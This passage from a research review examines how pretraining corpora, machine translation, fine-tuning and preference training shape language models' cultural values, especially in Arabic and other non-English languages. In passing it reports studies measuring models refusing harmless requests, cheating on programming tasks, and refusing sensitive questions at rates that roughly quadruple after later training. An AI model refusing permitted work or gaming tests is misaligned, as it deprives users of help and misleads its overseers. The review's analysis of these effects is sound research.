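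Wikipedia has more influence than its size suggests because developers often treat it as an example of good writing. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) notes that developers typically repeat Wikipedia and books several times during training. Some also filter web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, for example by keeping the pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts best. If Arabic Wikipedia has more text about Manchester than about Mansoura, web pages about Manchester will score higher on such a filter.

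Suppose 70% of the pages in an Arabic crawl are about Arab subjects and 30% are about Western ones. If the filter keeps 20% of the Arab pages and 40% of the Western pages, it retains 14 Arab pages and 12 Western pages out of every hundred. The Western share rises from 30% to 46%, even though nobody designed the filter to select for culture. Naous and colleagues did not test a filter of this kind, so the size of the effect in real corpora is unknown. A larger share of pages about Western subjects would not necessarily make the values in the corpus more Western, since an Arabic article about Las Vegas may well condemn gambling.

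The Egyptian Arabic edition of Wikipedia shows that a text's language label can be a poor guide to who wrote it. The edition has 1.6 million articles, about 400,000 more than the main Arabic edition. According to Alshahrani and colleagues, one user created 89% of them and another created 7%. These users put English content through fixed templates and Google Translate without checking the results. Alshahrani and colleagues give two different counts of the translated articles, more than a million in one place and about 700,000 (43% of the edition) in another. Nearly half of the edition's articles have fewer than 50 words.

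Wikipedia's records list human creators for all of these articles because registered users posted them, so a developer who removed bot-written pages would keep them. Alshahrani and colleagues argue that such articles don't reflect Egyptians' beliefs or opinions. This is surely right, but a forty-word article about a French village doesn't reflect anyone else's opinions either, and mainly takes up space that Egyptian writing could have filled.

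### When common words are also names

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models' mistakes are at most partly due to seeing Western entities too often and Arab ones too rarely, which is the explanation the corpus comparison suggests. They expanded the collection to 58,086 entities and gave almost all of them in both Arabic and English, to test a model on the same dish or town in two languages.

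Models adapted better to Arab contexts in English. Their Cultural Bias Scores fell to between 15% and 30% for names and places but stayed high for food and drink. Naous and Xu then gave models a passage and asked them to extract the entity it mentioned. This task measures recognition rather than preference between cultures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

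| | Arab entity, Arabic text | Western entity, Arabic text | Arab entity, English text | Western entity, English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The model recognizes Arab places and names almost perfectly in English but often misses them in Arabic, so the errors evidently don't come from a lack of knowledge about them. The gap between Arab and Western items in Arabic varies by category, and the model does better on Arab drinks than on Western ones. AceGPT-v2, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Arabic, recognized Arab food better than Western food in Arabic (88.6% against 79.5%) but did worse on Arab places than on Western ones (78.6% against 90.0%).

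To test whether rarity explained the models' errors, Naous and Xu counted how often each entity appears in 0.96 billion lines of Arabic and 3.1 billion lines of English from mC4, a public multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They used mC4 as a stand-in for the undisclosed corpora that current models are trained on. Models did poorly on some entities that appear fewer than ten times and best on those that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy dropped for entities that appear more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

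Many of the most frequent Arab entities are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* is a dish, but the word also means "flipped", and a search counts both uses. Suppose the word appears a million times and refers to the dish in only 50,000 cases, while "lasagna" appears 50,000 times and always refers to the dish. The model then has equally many examples of both dishes, but the odds that any one occurrence of *makloube* means food are only 1 to 19. If the word appears in a passage about lunch, and that raises the odds a hundredfold, they become 100 to 19, or a probability of about 84%. "Lasagna" in the same passage would certainly mean the dish. These invented figures show how a model could make more mistakes with the Arab dish without having read less about it.

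Naous and Xu tested this explanation on the hundred most common place names from each Arab country, using an Arabic dictionary to identify ambiguous names, meaning those with other meanings in Arabic. Most models recognized close to 90% of the unambiguous names, but even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on the ambiguous ones. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for the countries where ambiguous names were most common, compared with close to 90% for Western countries. It did best on the Comoros, whose place names mostly come from the Comorian language and have no other meaning in Arabic. The problem largely disappeared when Naous and Xu gave the model the same places in English.

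Capital letters account for part of the difference between the languages, because English uses them to distinguish "Mark" from "mark" and Arabic has none. Naous and Xu used entropy to measure how much the hundred most common first names vary in their part of speech. Entropy is zero if a word is always a noun. It was 0.80 bits in Arabic, 0.10 in English, and 0.27 in English with the capitals removed.

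Some Arabic names also have meanings in Persian, Urdu, Pashto and other languages written in Arabic script. The name of a Moroccan town, for instance, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Models recognized Arab places and dishes less well when the same string was common in these languages. The effect was smaller for first names, probably because speakers of these languages use many of the same names. But Persian and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, so a string that is common in Persian is often an ordinary word in Arabic too. It is therefore hard to tell how much the other languages contribute by themselves.

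Tokenization makes the ambiguity worse. Most tokenizers turn frequent strings into single tokens, so *makloube* the dish and *makloube* the adjective may become the same token. Models did worst on entities that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic whose tokenizer has 93,000 Arabic tokens. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best. These models also differ in age, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that a smaller vocabulary would improve any of them. Still, a developer who enlarges the Arabic vocabulary to serve Arabic speakers better could make this problem worse.

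Some of what looks like Western bias comes from Arabic spelling and vocabulary. For example, a model may mistake a town's name for an adjective, an error that is not evidence about its values. The ranking of the six corpora is less vulnerable to this problem because all six are in Arabic and share many ambiguous words.

### How much of the text is translated

Naous and colleagues suggest that machine translation may explain the high score of Arabic web text. The main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who searched for sentences that appear on the web in more than one language. They took matched sentence pairs from Common Crawl and merged pairs that shared a sentence, so an English sentence matched to both a Spanish and a Portuguese one formed a group of three. The resulting dataset contains 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

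Of these sentences, 57% belonged to groups of three or more languages. Translations were worse in groups with more languages. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for sentences in two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more, which suggests that most of the latter were machine translations. In the underlying web crawls, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a counterpart in another language, but these figures include originals as well as translations. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in languages with little online text. Arabic has far more text than those languages, so this conclusion may not apply to it.

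The subject matter of the translated text may bear more directly on values. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" accounted for 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up a hundred of these widely translated sentences, most of which came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken seriously at work or deciding to be happy. They found no sign that the articles had been translated into English, so the articles were probably written in English and then translated into other languages to attract advertising revenue.

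Advice of this kind carries norms, unlike an article about a French village. Telling readers to put their own happiness first implies a view of what they owe their families, and that view remains after translation into Arabic. English-language values could plausibly enter Arabic pretraining data through such pages. But Thompson and colleagues classified the articles by topic, not by the views they expressed, and nobody has measured whether such text changes a model's answers.

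Their crawls also end in February 2020. More recent checks of web corpora are small. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), annotators judged 9% of a sample of Arabic documents unnatural, with a margin of 5% to 13%. The problems they listed across languages were mostly advertisements, menus and lists of goods, so this figure does not measure how much of the text was machine-translated. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked annotators of the corpus's next release, *HPLT 3.0*, to count "very obvious machine translation" as unnatural too. Arabic was not among the 23 languages they checked, and the judgements were unreliable, with one annotator marking 34% of Czech texts as unnatural and another marking 1%.

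The share of machine-translated text in current Arabic corpora is unknown, partly because software can't yet detect it reliably. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors work well on the kind of text they were trained on, but miss more machine translation when the subject or the translation system changes. Better translation systems also leave fewer traces in the text.

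Some translated text is now included in pretraining data deliberately. Oepen and colleagues describe machine-translating very high-quality English documents to produce more pretraining data for underrepresented languages. This may well improve a model's fluency and general knowledge, but it also means that more of the training text in those languages was first written for readers of English.

### Rewriting Arabic text to change a model's values

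If pretraining text affects values, a developer could try to change the text. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, did this with Arabic web text and called the method *native alignment*. GPT-4 rewrote about 10,000 passages following a set of instructions. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, to imitate these rewrites, then used it to rewrite 10 billion tokens. Finally, they continued pretraining Llama 3, first on 100 billion tokens of ordinary mixed text and then on the rewritten Arabic.

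The four model versions below were tested on ACVA, a benchmark of Arab culture, values and social norms, and on ArabicMMLU, which covers school and general knowledge. All four have 8 billion parameters and received the same Arabic supervised fine-tuning. Two also received DPO on Arabic preference data.

| Training | ACVA, clean subset | ACVA, all | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 55.6 | 57.1 | 41.7 |
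| Llama 3 with DPO | 60.1 | 61.5 | 39.8 |
| Native alignment | 66.6 | 67.0 | 41.1 |
| Native alignment with DPO | 68.2 | 66.0 | 39.6 |

Without DPO, the natively aligned model scores about ten points higher than ordinary Llama 3 on ACVA. DPO raises ordinary Llama 3's score by between four and five points. It raises the natively aligned model's score by 1.6 points on the clean subset but lowers it by 1.0 on the full set. These results are weak support for Liang and colleagues' claim that the two methods are complementary.

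A larger problem is that the model with native alignment was also trained on the 100 billion tokens of additional ordinary text, some of it Arabic, while the Llama 3 it was compared with was not. Its lead could come from this extra training as much as from the rewriting. For the 70-billion-parameter base models, the same treatment lowered the score on the clean subset of ACVA from 83.7 to 82.6 but raised it on the full set from 80.3 to 81.4.

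Liang and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, training one model on original text and another on the same amount of rewritten text. GPT-4 rated the second model's answers as both less harmful and more helpful. But the questions were Arabic translations of prompts from an English collection designed to provoke offensive answers, so this experiment measures the effect of rewriting on general safety. The team's experiment on Arab culture doesn't isolate that effect. ACVA also marks answers against a key, so it tests knowledge, as do the questions about Japan in Takase and Honda's study.

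It is also unclear whose norms the rewritten text contains. Liang and colleagues instructed GPT-4, in English, to exclude anything "illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts". They didn't name a country, although laws differ between Arab countries (Lebanon allows the sale of alcohol and Kuwait forbids it). The output of GPT-4, an American company's model, therefore determined what counted as offensive to Arabs, and a Chinese model then applied that standard to billions of words. The team was based in China and Saudi Arabia and included at least one native Arabic speaker, who checked the translated test questions. But they don't report comparing the rewritten text with the opinions of Arabic speakers in any country.

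They also describe avoiding controversial issues as a potentially safe strategy for a language model. That may make sense for a chatbot's answers, but a model learns what people disagree about from its corpus. If a rewriter softens a furious Tunisian column about equal inheritance for daughters and the equally furious replies, the Arabic will be cleaner and less hateful, but it will also contain less of what Tunisians on either side believe.

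## Llama and Qwen checkpoints: whether fine-tuning or preference training moves values

Data that developers choose for other reasons can change a model's stances after pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues tracked such changes in four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion, through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization. They saved copies of each model during training, called *checkpoints*, and asked every copy the same questions so they could assign each change to the stage in which it occurred.

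The 550 questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped them by subject and kept eleven subjects on which people clearly disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave the same stance label to 93% of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on which model classifies them.

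Two numbers describe each change. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the probability of a stance s on a topic between the start and the end of a training stage:

M(s) = v_end(s) − v_start(s)

The probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition add up to one, so their drift magnitudes add up to zero. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that a stance needs to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Suppose support for immigration starts at 0.30, peaks at 0.50 (with an interval from 0.46 to 0.54) and ends at 0.45. If it first reaches 0.46 after 200 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.2 and the drift magnitude is 0.15 (0.45 − 0.30). A short drift time means that the change came early, whatever its size.

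### What models learn from WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two public datasets. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They also used about 47,000 of the roughly 52,000 instructions with answers in Alpaca, which another OpenAI model generated from 175 examples written by people.

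On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. In the WildChat run, the probability of a neutral answer was close to its peak after only 9% of training. Checkpoints were saved every 500 steps over about 6,000 steps, so this was probably the first checkpoint after the start, and the shift may have happened even sooner.

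These differences reflect the data. The researchers searched both datasets for examples similar to the test questions and classified their stances. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% resembled refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on WildChat apparently learns GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides, although the dataset's makers mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

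What models learn from Alpaca is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that synthetic data makes models overly agreeable. But agreeing with the user can mean opposing the topic, since a model that answers "yes" when asked whether to stop immigration counts as opposing immigration. Several of the eleven topics are also worded as progressive aims, including "climate change action" and "gender equality and lgbtq+ rights", so Alpaca's supportive answers could partly reflect the political leanings of the model that wrote them.

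Deleting the relevant examples from the fine-tuning data may not remove such leanings. Google DeepMind's informal 2026 post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes fine-tuning the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like its teacher, the resulting model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect. When the researchers kept those prompts but replaced the answers with ones from other models, the doubts largely disappeared.

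One exception was how much negative emotion the model expressed when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, which depended more on the prompts and the base model than on the teacher. The experiments also didn't test stances on social questions. But if stances spread as the date confusion did, a developer could delete every conversation about immigration from WildChat and still end up with a model as reluctant as GPT-3.5 to discuss it.

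### Why preference data often changes less

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models on preference data. They used 60,908 pairs of answers from each of two public datasets: UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared DPO with two other algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from a reward model. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) resembles DPO but does without the reference model. The SimPO loss is

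L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ) ]

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Dividing by length stops the algorithm from favouring short answers merely because they contain fewer tokens to multiply together.

The researchers conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift", which they attribute to the small value gap between the two answers in each preference pair. They measured this gap as the straight-line distance between the answers' stance distributions. Two answers that are 80% and 75% supportive of a policy, and otherwise neutral, are about 0.07 apart, while an answer that fully supports the policy and one that fully opposes it are about 1.41 apart. For most pairs in both datasets the distance was very small because the answers differed mainly in features such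 as length and tone, so training on them changes a model's style rather than its stance.

However, the paper's own UltraFeedback figures are hard to call minimal. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

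SimPO's shift of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 the paper cites to show how fine-tuning on Alpaca shapes values. The largest shift, 0.27 on climate change, is about 70% as large as WildChat's effect on neutrality about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues don't name the starting model for these figures, so the comparisons are approximate. They also cite the short drift times as evidence of minimal change, though these show only that the changes came early.

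With PPO and SimPO, almost all the change was from neutral to supportive answers, possibly because GPT-4, as a judge, preferred substantive answers to evasive ones. A minority of pairs judged this way could push a model steadily in one direction even if most pairs had no value gap. The distances wouldn't show this, because they measure how far apart two answers are but not which stance the judge preferred.

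### Preference pairs that take opposite sides

To test whether a wider value gap would change the result, Bhatia and colleagues made their own preference data. For each of 9,453 prompts from the two datasets, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote one answer that supported a given value and one that opposed it. The supportive answer was always labeled as preferred in one version of the data and as rejected in the other. The table shows the change in the preferred stance on immigration for the smaller Llama model.

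| Fine-tuned on | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

Preference training with DPO can overturn the values a model learned in fine-tuning, and how much it changes them depends partly on the data. The WildChat model's opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 when the preferred answers opposed it, and its support rose by 0.84 when they supported it.

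The explanations for the differences between algorithms are less convincing. Bhatia and colleagues write that PPO largely preserves a model's values because it penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model. This fits the WildChat model but not the Alpaca model, whose opposition to immigration rose by 0.37 under PPO. The paper lists only one penalty setting for PPO, so the penalty alone can't explain the contrast. A more likely reason is that PPO learns only from answers the model generates. If the WildChat model nearly always declines to take sides, it produces few opposing answers that the reward model could score highly. DPO and SimPO don't have this problem because their training data includes an opposing answer for every prompt.

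The paper reports the same drift magnitudes for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen on every topic, to two decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it is unclear which model the figures describe.

Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO amplifies a stance the model already holds but moves it only part of the way towards one it doesn't. The results for Qwen 3 fine-tuned on WildChat fit this claim. DPO raised the model's support for climate action by 0.37 when the preferred answers were supportive, but raised its opposition by only 0.08 when the preferred answers were opposed. Llama 3's opposition rose more than its support, by 0.57 compared with 0.44.

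SimPO moved the models less than DPO did, which the researchers attribute to its margin. Once the preferred answer leads by more than γ, further training on the loss changes the model little. But the drift stayed about the same when they tried other values of γ, which would be surprising if the margin limited it. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's parameters. Following recommended settings, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for PPO and SimPO, a twentyfold difference. Their additional tests varied γ, β and PPO's penalty but not the learning rate, so it is uncertain how much of DPO's larger effect comes from DPO itself.

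The value gap explains only some of the results. It fits those for DPO, where the ordinary data barely changed support for immigration (+0.02) and the synthetic data changed it greatly. But PPO and SimPO increased support for immigration and climate action more with UltraFeedback than with synthetic pairs that favoured support, and this holds for every model with published figures. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so the models trained on it for longer, and many small changes may have added up to more than fewer large ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a large preference dataset will leave a model's stances unchanged just because its average value gap is small.

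### Evidence from other models

Gemini offers some support for the idea that fine-tuning matters most. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, another informal post from 2026, by Google DeepMind, compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with pretrained versions that the researchers gave supervised fine-tuning but no later training. The two kinds behaved much alike on tests of how they handle ethical dilemmas, how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they cheat on programming tasks.

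The result reflects pretraining and fine-tuning together, since both kinds of model had been through both. It concerns safety behaviour, and a model can be equally safe whether it favours or opposes the death penalty. Google DeepMind's researchers decline to extend the result to other model families and warn that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

An older study suggests that some opinions come from pretraining and that later training does not change them. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, before and after fine-tuning and preference training. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked about 180 countries by how likely each model was to name them. Models with the same base gave very similar rankings,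 regardless of later training. One of them, Starling, was trained with a reward model that has a strong ranking of its own, but hardly any of it appeared in Starling's answers.

The country rankings are compatible with the results on immigration. WildChat contains many conversations that resemble questions about immigration, while questions about the best and worst countries are probably rare in later training data. Ryan and colleagues similarly conclude from the Starling result that a model keeps its base model's preferences on subjects that preference training doesn't cover. The measures also differ. Bhatia and colleagues classified models' free-form answers, whereas the country rankings come from the probabilities of fixed sentences. A model could learn to refuse to name the worst country and still assign each candidate nearly the same probability as before.

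Later training changed how closely models' answers to survey questions matched opinion in different countries. Ryan and colleagues took 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries and measured how similar each model's answers were to those of each population. Before later training, Llama 2 was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion by 2.5 percentage points. The chat version was closer to American opinion by 3.5 points. Llama 2 was also closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, by 0.3 points before later training and 4.5 points after, while its similarity to American opinion relative to German and Australian opinion hardly changed. The other models followed the same pattern. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 between fine-tuning and preference training, so the researchers couldn't determine which of the two was responsible for the change in that model. The cause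 is uncertain for the other models too, because the researchers did no training themselves and compared released models that differ in many ways.

### Fine-tuning in one language and testing in another

Bhatia and colleagues trained and tested models only in English and explicitly excluded pretraining from their study. Their results therefore show that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can change a model's stance on immigration in English, but not whether its stance also changes in Hindi.

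Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, studied a similar question in mT5, an older Google model trained on text in many languages. They trained it further on Wikipedia text or on verses from the Bible or the Quran, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. All three sources were *parallel* texts, meaning that the versions in different languages were translations of the same sentences. The researchers then tested the model in 13 languages with 237 statements based on the World Values Survey. Each statement had a blank and two possible fillers, such as "important" and "unimportant" for "It is ___ to do interesting work".

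After training on 2,000 sentences of religious text, between 9% and 43% of the model's answers changed, depending on the languages involved. The range was 7% to 35% for Wikipedia text and for English news articles, used as a comparison. So training in one language can change answers in another, but the language of the training text mattered little. In each test language, mostly the same questions changed whichever language the model had trained on, and just 14% of the changes occurred with only one of the training languages.

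If Farsi text had passed on Iranian values and Korean text had passed on Korean values, far more of the changes should have been specific to one language. Choenni and colleagues estimated which training sentences contributed most to each change. When training in two languages led to the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the text may not have been the main cause of the changes.

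Perhaps the model had no firm answer to many of the questions. With only two options, an answer with a probability of 51% can flip after almost any further training, and the same answers would flip whatever the text was about. The study's authors didn't test this directly, but they suspect that the model is more confident in some answers than others. Agreement with real survey results was low before and after training.

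Training on all four languages together kept the model's answers in different languages more distinct and made the similarities between languages more like those between the corresponding countries. Training on a single language pushed the answers in all test languages in much the same direction. This is some evidence for fine-tuning on several languages at once, but it comes from a small model that learned to fill gaps in text and never learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore resembles continual pretraining more than the fine-tuning of a chatbot.

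When Ryan and colleagues tested chatbots in languages other than English, they measured ability, not values. Fine-tuning often improved reading comprehension in the nine languages they tested, even in models their developers meant to be mainly English. The fine-tuning data for one of these models, Tülu 2, was 13.1% non-English, mostly because users had shared chatbot conversations in other languages. Such data can bring its source's outlook into those languages along with the skills, but the researchers didn't test for this.

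Within English, fine-tuning favoured American speakers. Models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player describes the word to another. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy was low for American, Indian and Nigerian conversations, and differed by no more than about one percentage point between them. Fine-tuning one Mistral model raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. After all training, the largest gap between groups in any model was 17.1 points. Accuracy rose for all three groups, but a model that understands Indian speakers less well may also misjudge what they want to know about a moral question.

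### Middle Eastern values in four languages

A broader comparison comes from Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models. Most prompts told the model to imagine being a citizen of one of 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries, or asked how an average citizen would answer. Each prompt was in English or in the country's main language, which was Arabic, Persian or Turkish. An answer's score depends on its distance from the average answer in the survey:

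score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

On a question with options from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2 when the survey average is 3.2 scores 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.60.

Prompting in the local language moved the models' answers further from local opinion, lowering the score by 0.050 on average, or about 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including models built for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues admit that they can't separate cultural understanding from language ability, and that the models' weaker command of these languages could explain the drop. The result counts against the idea that a prompt in Persian automatically brings out Iranian values, but it isn't evidence that the models hold more Western values in Persian.

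The models' answers also varied less by country when the prompts were in Arabic. Models gave the same answer to a question for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries 66.5% of the time in Arabic and 46.5% of the time in English. Real opinion differs a good deal between countries such as Iraq and Sudan. ALLaM, a model specialized in Arabic, gave the same answer for all 14 countries on only 22.6% of the questions. More Arabic training may have helped it distinguish between Arab countries, but a comparison of finished models can't show which stage of training was responsible.

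For some model families, the researchers could compare training stages. The developers of OLMo 3 released a checkpoint of its 32-billion-parameter version after every stage. The table shows how that model, answering as an imagined citizen, responded to 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

| After | Refusals | Score of the answers given |
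|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Fine-tuning brought the largest gain in local fit, as the Llama and Qwen results would suggest. DPO added another 0.071, more than half the gain from fine-tuning. Some of that gain may not be real, because a model can raise its average by refusing questions it would have got wrong. But a smaller OLMo model's score still rose from 0.513 after pretraining to 0.581 after DPO when the researchers counted only the questions it had answered at all four stages.

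The clearest effect of the stages after fine-tuning was on refusals, which nearly quadrupled. Fine-tuning on WildChat also produced neutral models, so a reluctance to take sides can evidently come from either fine-tuning or preference training, depending on which data contains it.

Zahraei and colleagues believe that these refusals hide knowledge the model still has. When a model refused a sensitive question, they looked at the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. These hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The difference is small, and the refused questions may have been easier to answer correctly. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared. Human reviewers also found that 27% of 500 supposed refusals contained a real answer, although excluding such cases slightly increased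 the difference on the smaller set of 29 questions.

The figures for OLMo's stages come only from English prompts, so they don't show whether fine-tuning also improved local fit in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. The refusal rates suggest that the effects of later training don't fully carry over to other languages. When prompted to imagine themselves as citizens, the 26 models refused an average of 24.1% of the sensitive questions in English but only 16.2% in the local languages. When the prompt asked about an average citizen instead, the rates were 17.6% and 16.4%. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that safety training uses mostly English data, so models are worse at recognizing risky questions in other languages. If so, a model may decline to discuss homosexuality with an English speaker but offer an opinion on it to a Persian speaker, without having different values in the two languages.

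## Instruction data translated from English

A developer fine-tuning a model for Hindi needs thousands of instructions with good answers, and far more of these exist in English than in Hindi. The developer can translate both the instructions and the answers (*full translation*), translate only the instructions and have a model write the answers in Hindi (*new answers*), or ask Hindi speakers to write both (*native data*). Supervised fine-tuning strongly influences a model's stances, so this choice could affect the model's values as well as its fluency.

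### One question by three routes

An English dataset might contain the question "My mother is 78 and lives alone. How do I talk to her about moving into assisted living?" The answer might advise the user to choose a calm moment, stress that the decision is the mother's, visit several facilities together, check what Medicare covers, and see a counsellor if the guilt becomes too much.

Full translation into Hindi keeps all of this. An Indian reader would notice Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, and might delete it. But because the Hindi has no mistakes, they could easily miss the assumptions that the mother should decide for herself, that the matter concerns only two people and that guilt calls for counselling.

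If a model writes a new answer, its only input is the Hindi question. The answer may mention siblings, a live-in attendant or what the relatives will think, but it will still discuss how to move the mother out of her home, because that is the question. The advice will also reflect what the model has learned about such families, perhaps mostly from English text.

A Hindi speaker writing from scratch might ask how three brothers should share the cost of their mother's care, or whether a daughter may take her in when the sons object. The writer might also ask about care homes, since many Hindi speakers live far from their parents. Native data lets the writer decide what the problem is, though it doesn't guarantee a traditional answer.

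### Bactrian-X and Okapi

Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) built *Bactrian-X*, an early large dataset with newly generated answers. They took 52,000 English instructions from Alpaca and 15,000 from Dolly, a collection by employees of the software company Databricks. They translated these into 51 other languages with Google Translate and used ChatGPT to answer each translation. Including the English originals, the dataset has about 3.4 million instruction-answer pairs.

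The team generated new answers to avoid ones that read like translations, and this was also cheaper. Translating the instructions cost about $10,000 and generating the answers about $3,000. The answers were three times as long as the instructions and their accompanying text, so translating them at the same rate would have cost about $30,000.

Li, Koto and colleagues checked the instructions by translating a sample back into English and comparing it with the originals. Most languages scored well, but this method only catches translation errors, so the question about assisted living would pass easily. Native speakers also rated the fluency and informativeness of answers in six languages. More than 80% of the answers in Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese were satisfactory, but many in Tamil and Burmese were poor. The raters did not judge whether the advice suited their country, and the researchers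 left a comparison with translated answers to future work.

The questions in Bactrian-X match across languages, but the answers come from different sources. English kept its original answers, while ChatGPT, then running on a version of GPT-3.5, answered the translated prompts. Bhatia and colleagues found that Alpaca's answers on contested topics were mostly supportive, while GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat were mostly neutral. A model fine-tuned on Bactrian-X might therefore learn to take sides in English and stay neutral in Hindi, for reasons unrelated to Hindi speakers. The Bactrian-X researchers tested the models' abilities but didn't look for such differences.

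Okapi, another 2023 dataset that relied on translation from English, has 52,000 instructions with answers in each language, as well as preference data. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) reports these details and still uses the dataset in its experiments.

### Native and translated data compared

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared native data with fully translated data. Volunteers for the Aya initiative had written the native examples in Spanish (3,854), Russian (423) and Chinese (3,944). The researchers took equal numbers of Aya's English examples and translated them once with Google Translate and once with Cohere's language model Command R. They fine-tuned eight base models, all now several generations old: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of Gemma and five of Qwen 1.5.

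The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended answers, with a maximum total of 250.

| Test | Original language | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese knowledge (CMMLU) | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Reading (TyDi QA) | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| Reading (XQuAD) | English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
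| Maths (MGSM) | English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Open-ended questions | English | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

Native data helped on the Chinese and Russian tests but made little difference on translated maths and general knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap between native and translated data appears on tests originally written in the language being tested and on tests where the model has to write its answer. On the written tests, stronger models showed larger gaps, perhaps because weaker ones made too many other mistakes for the training data to matter.

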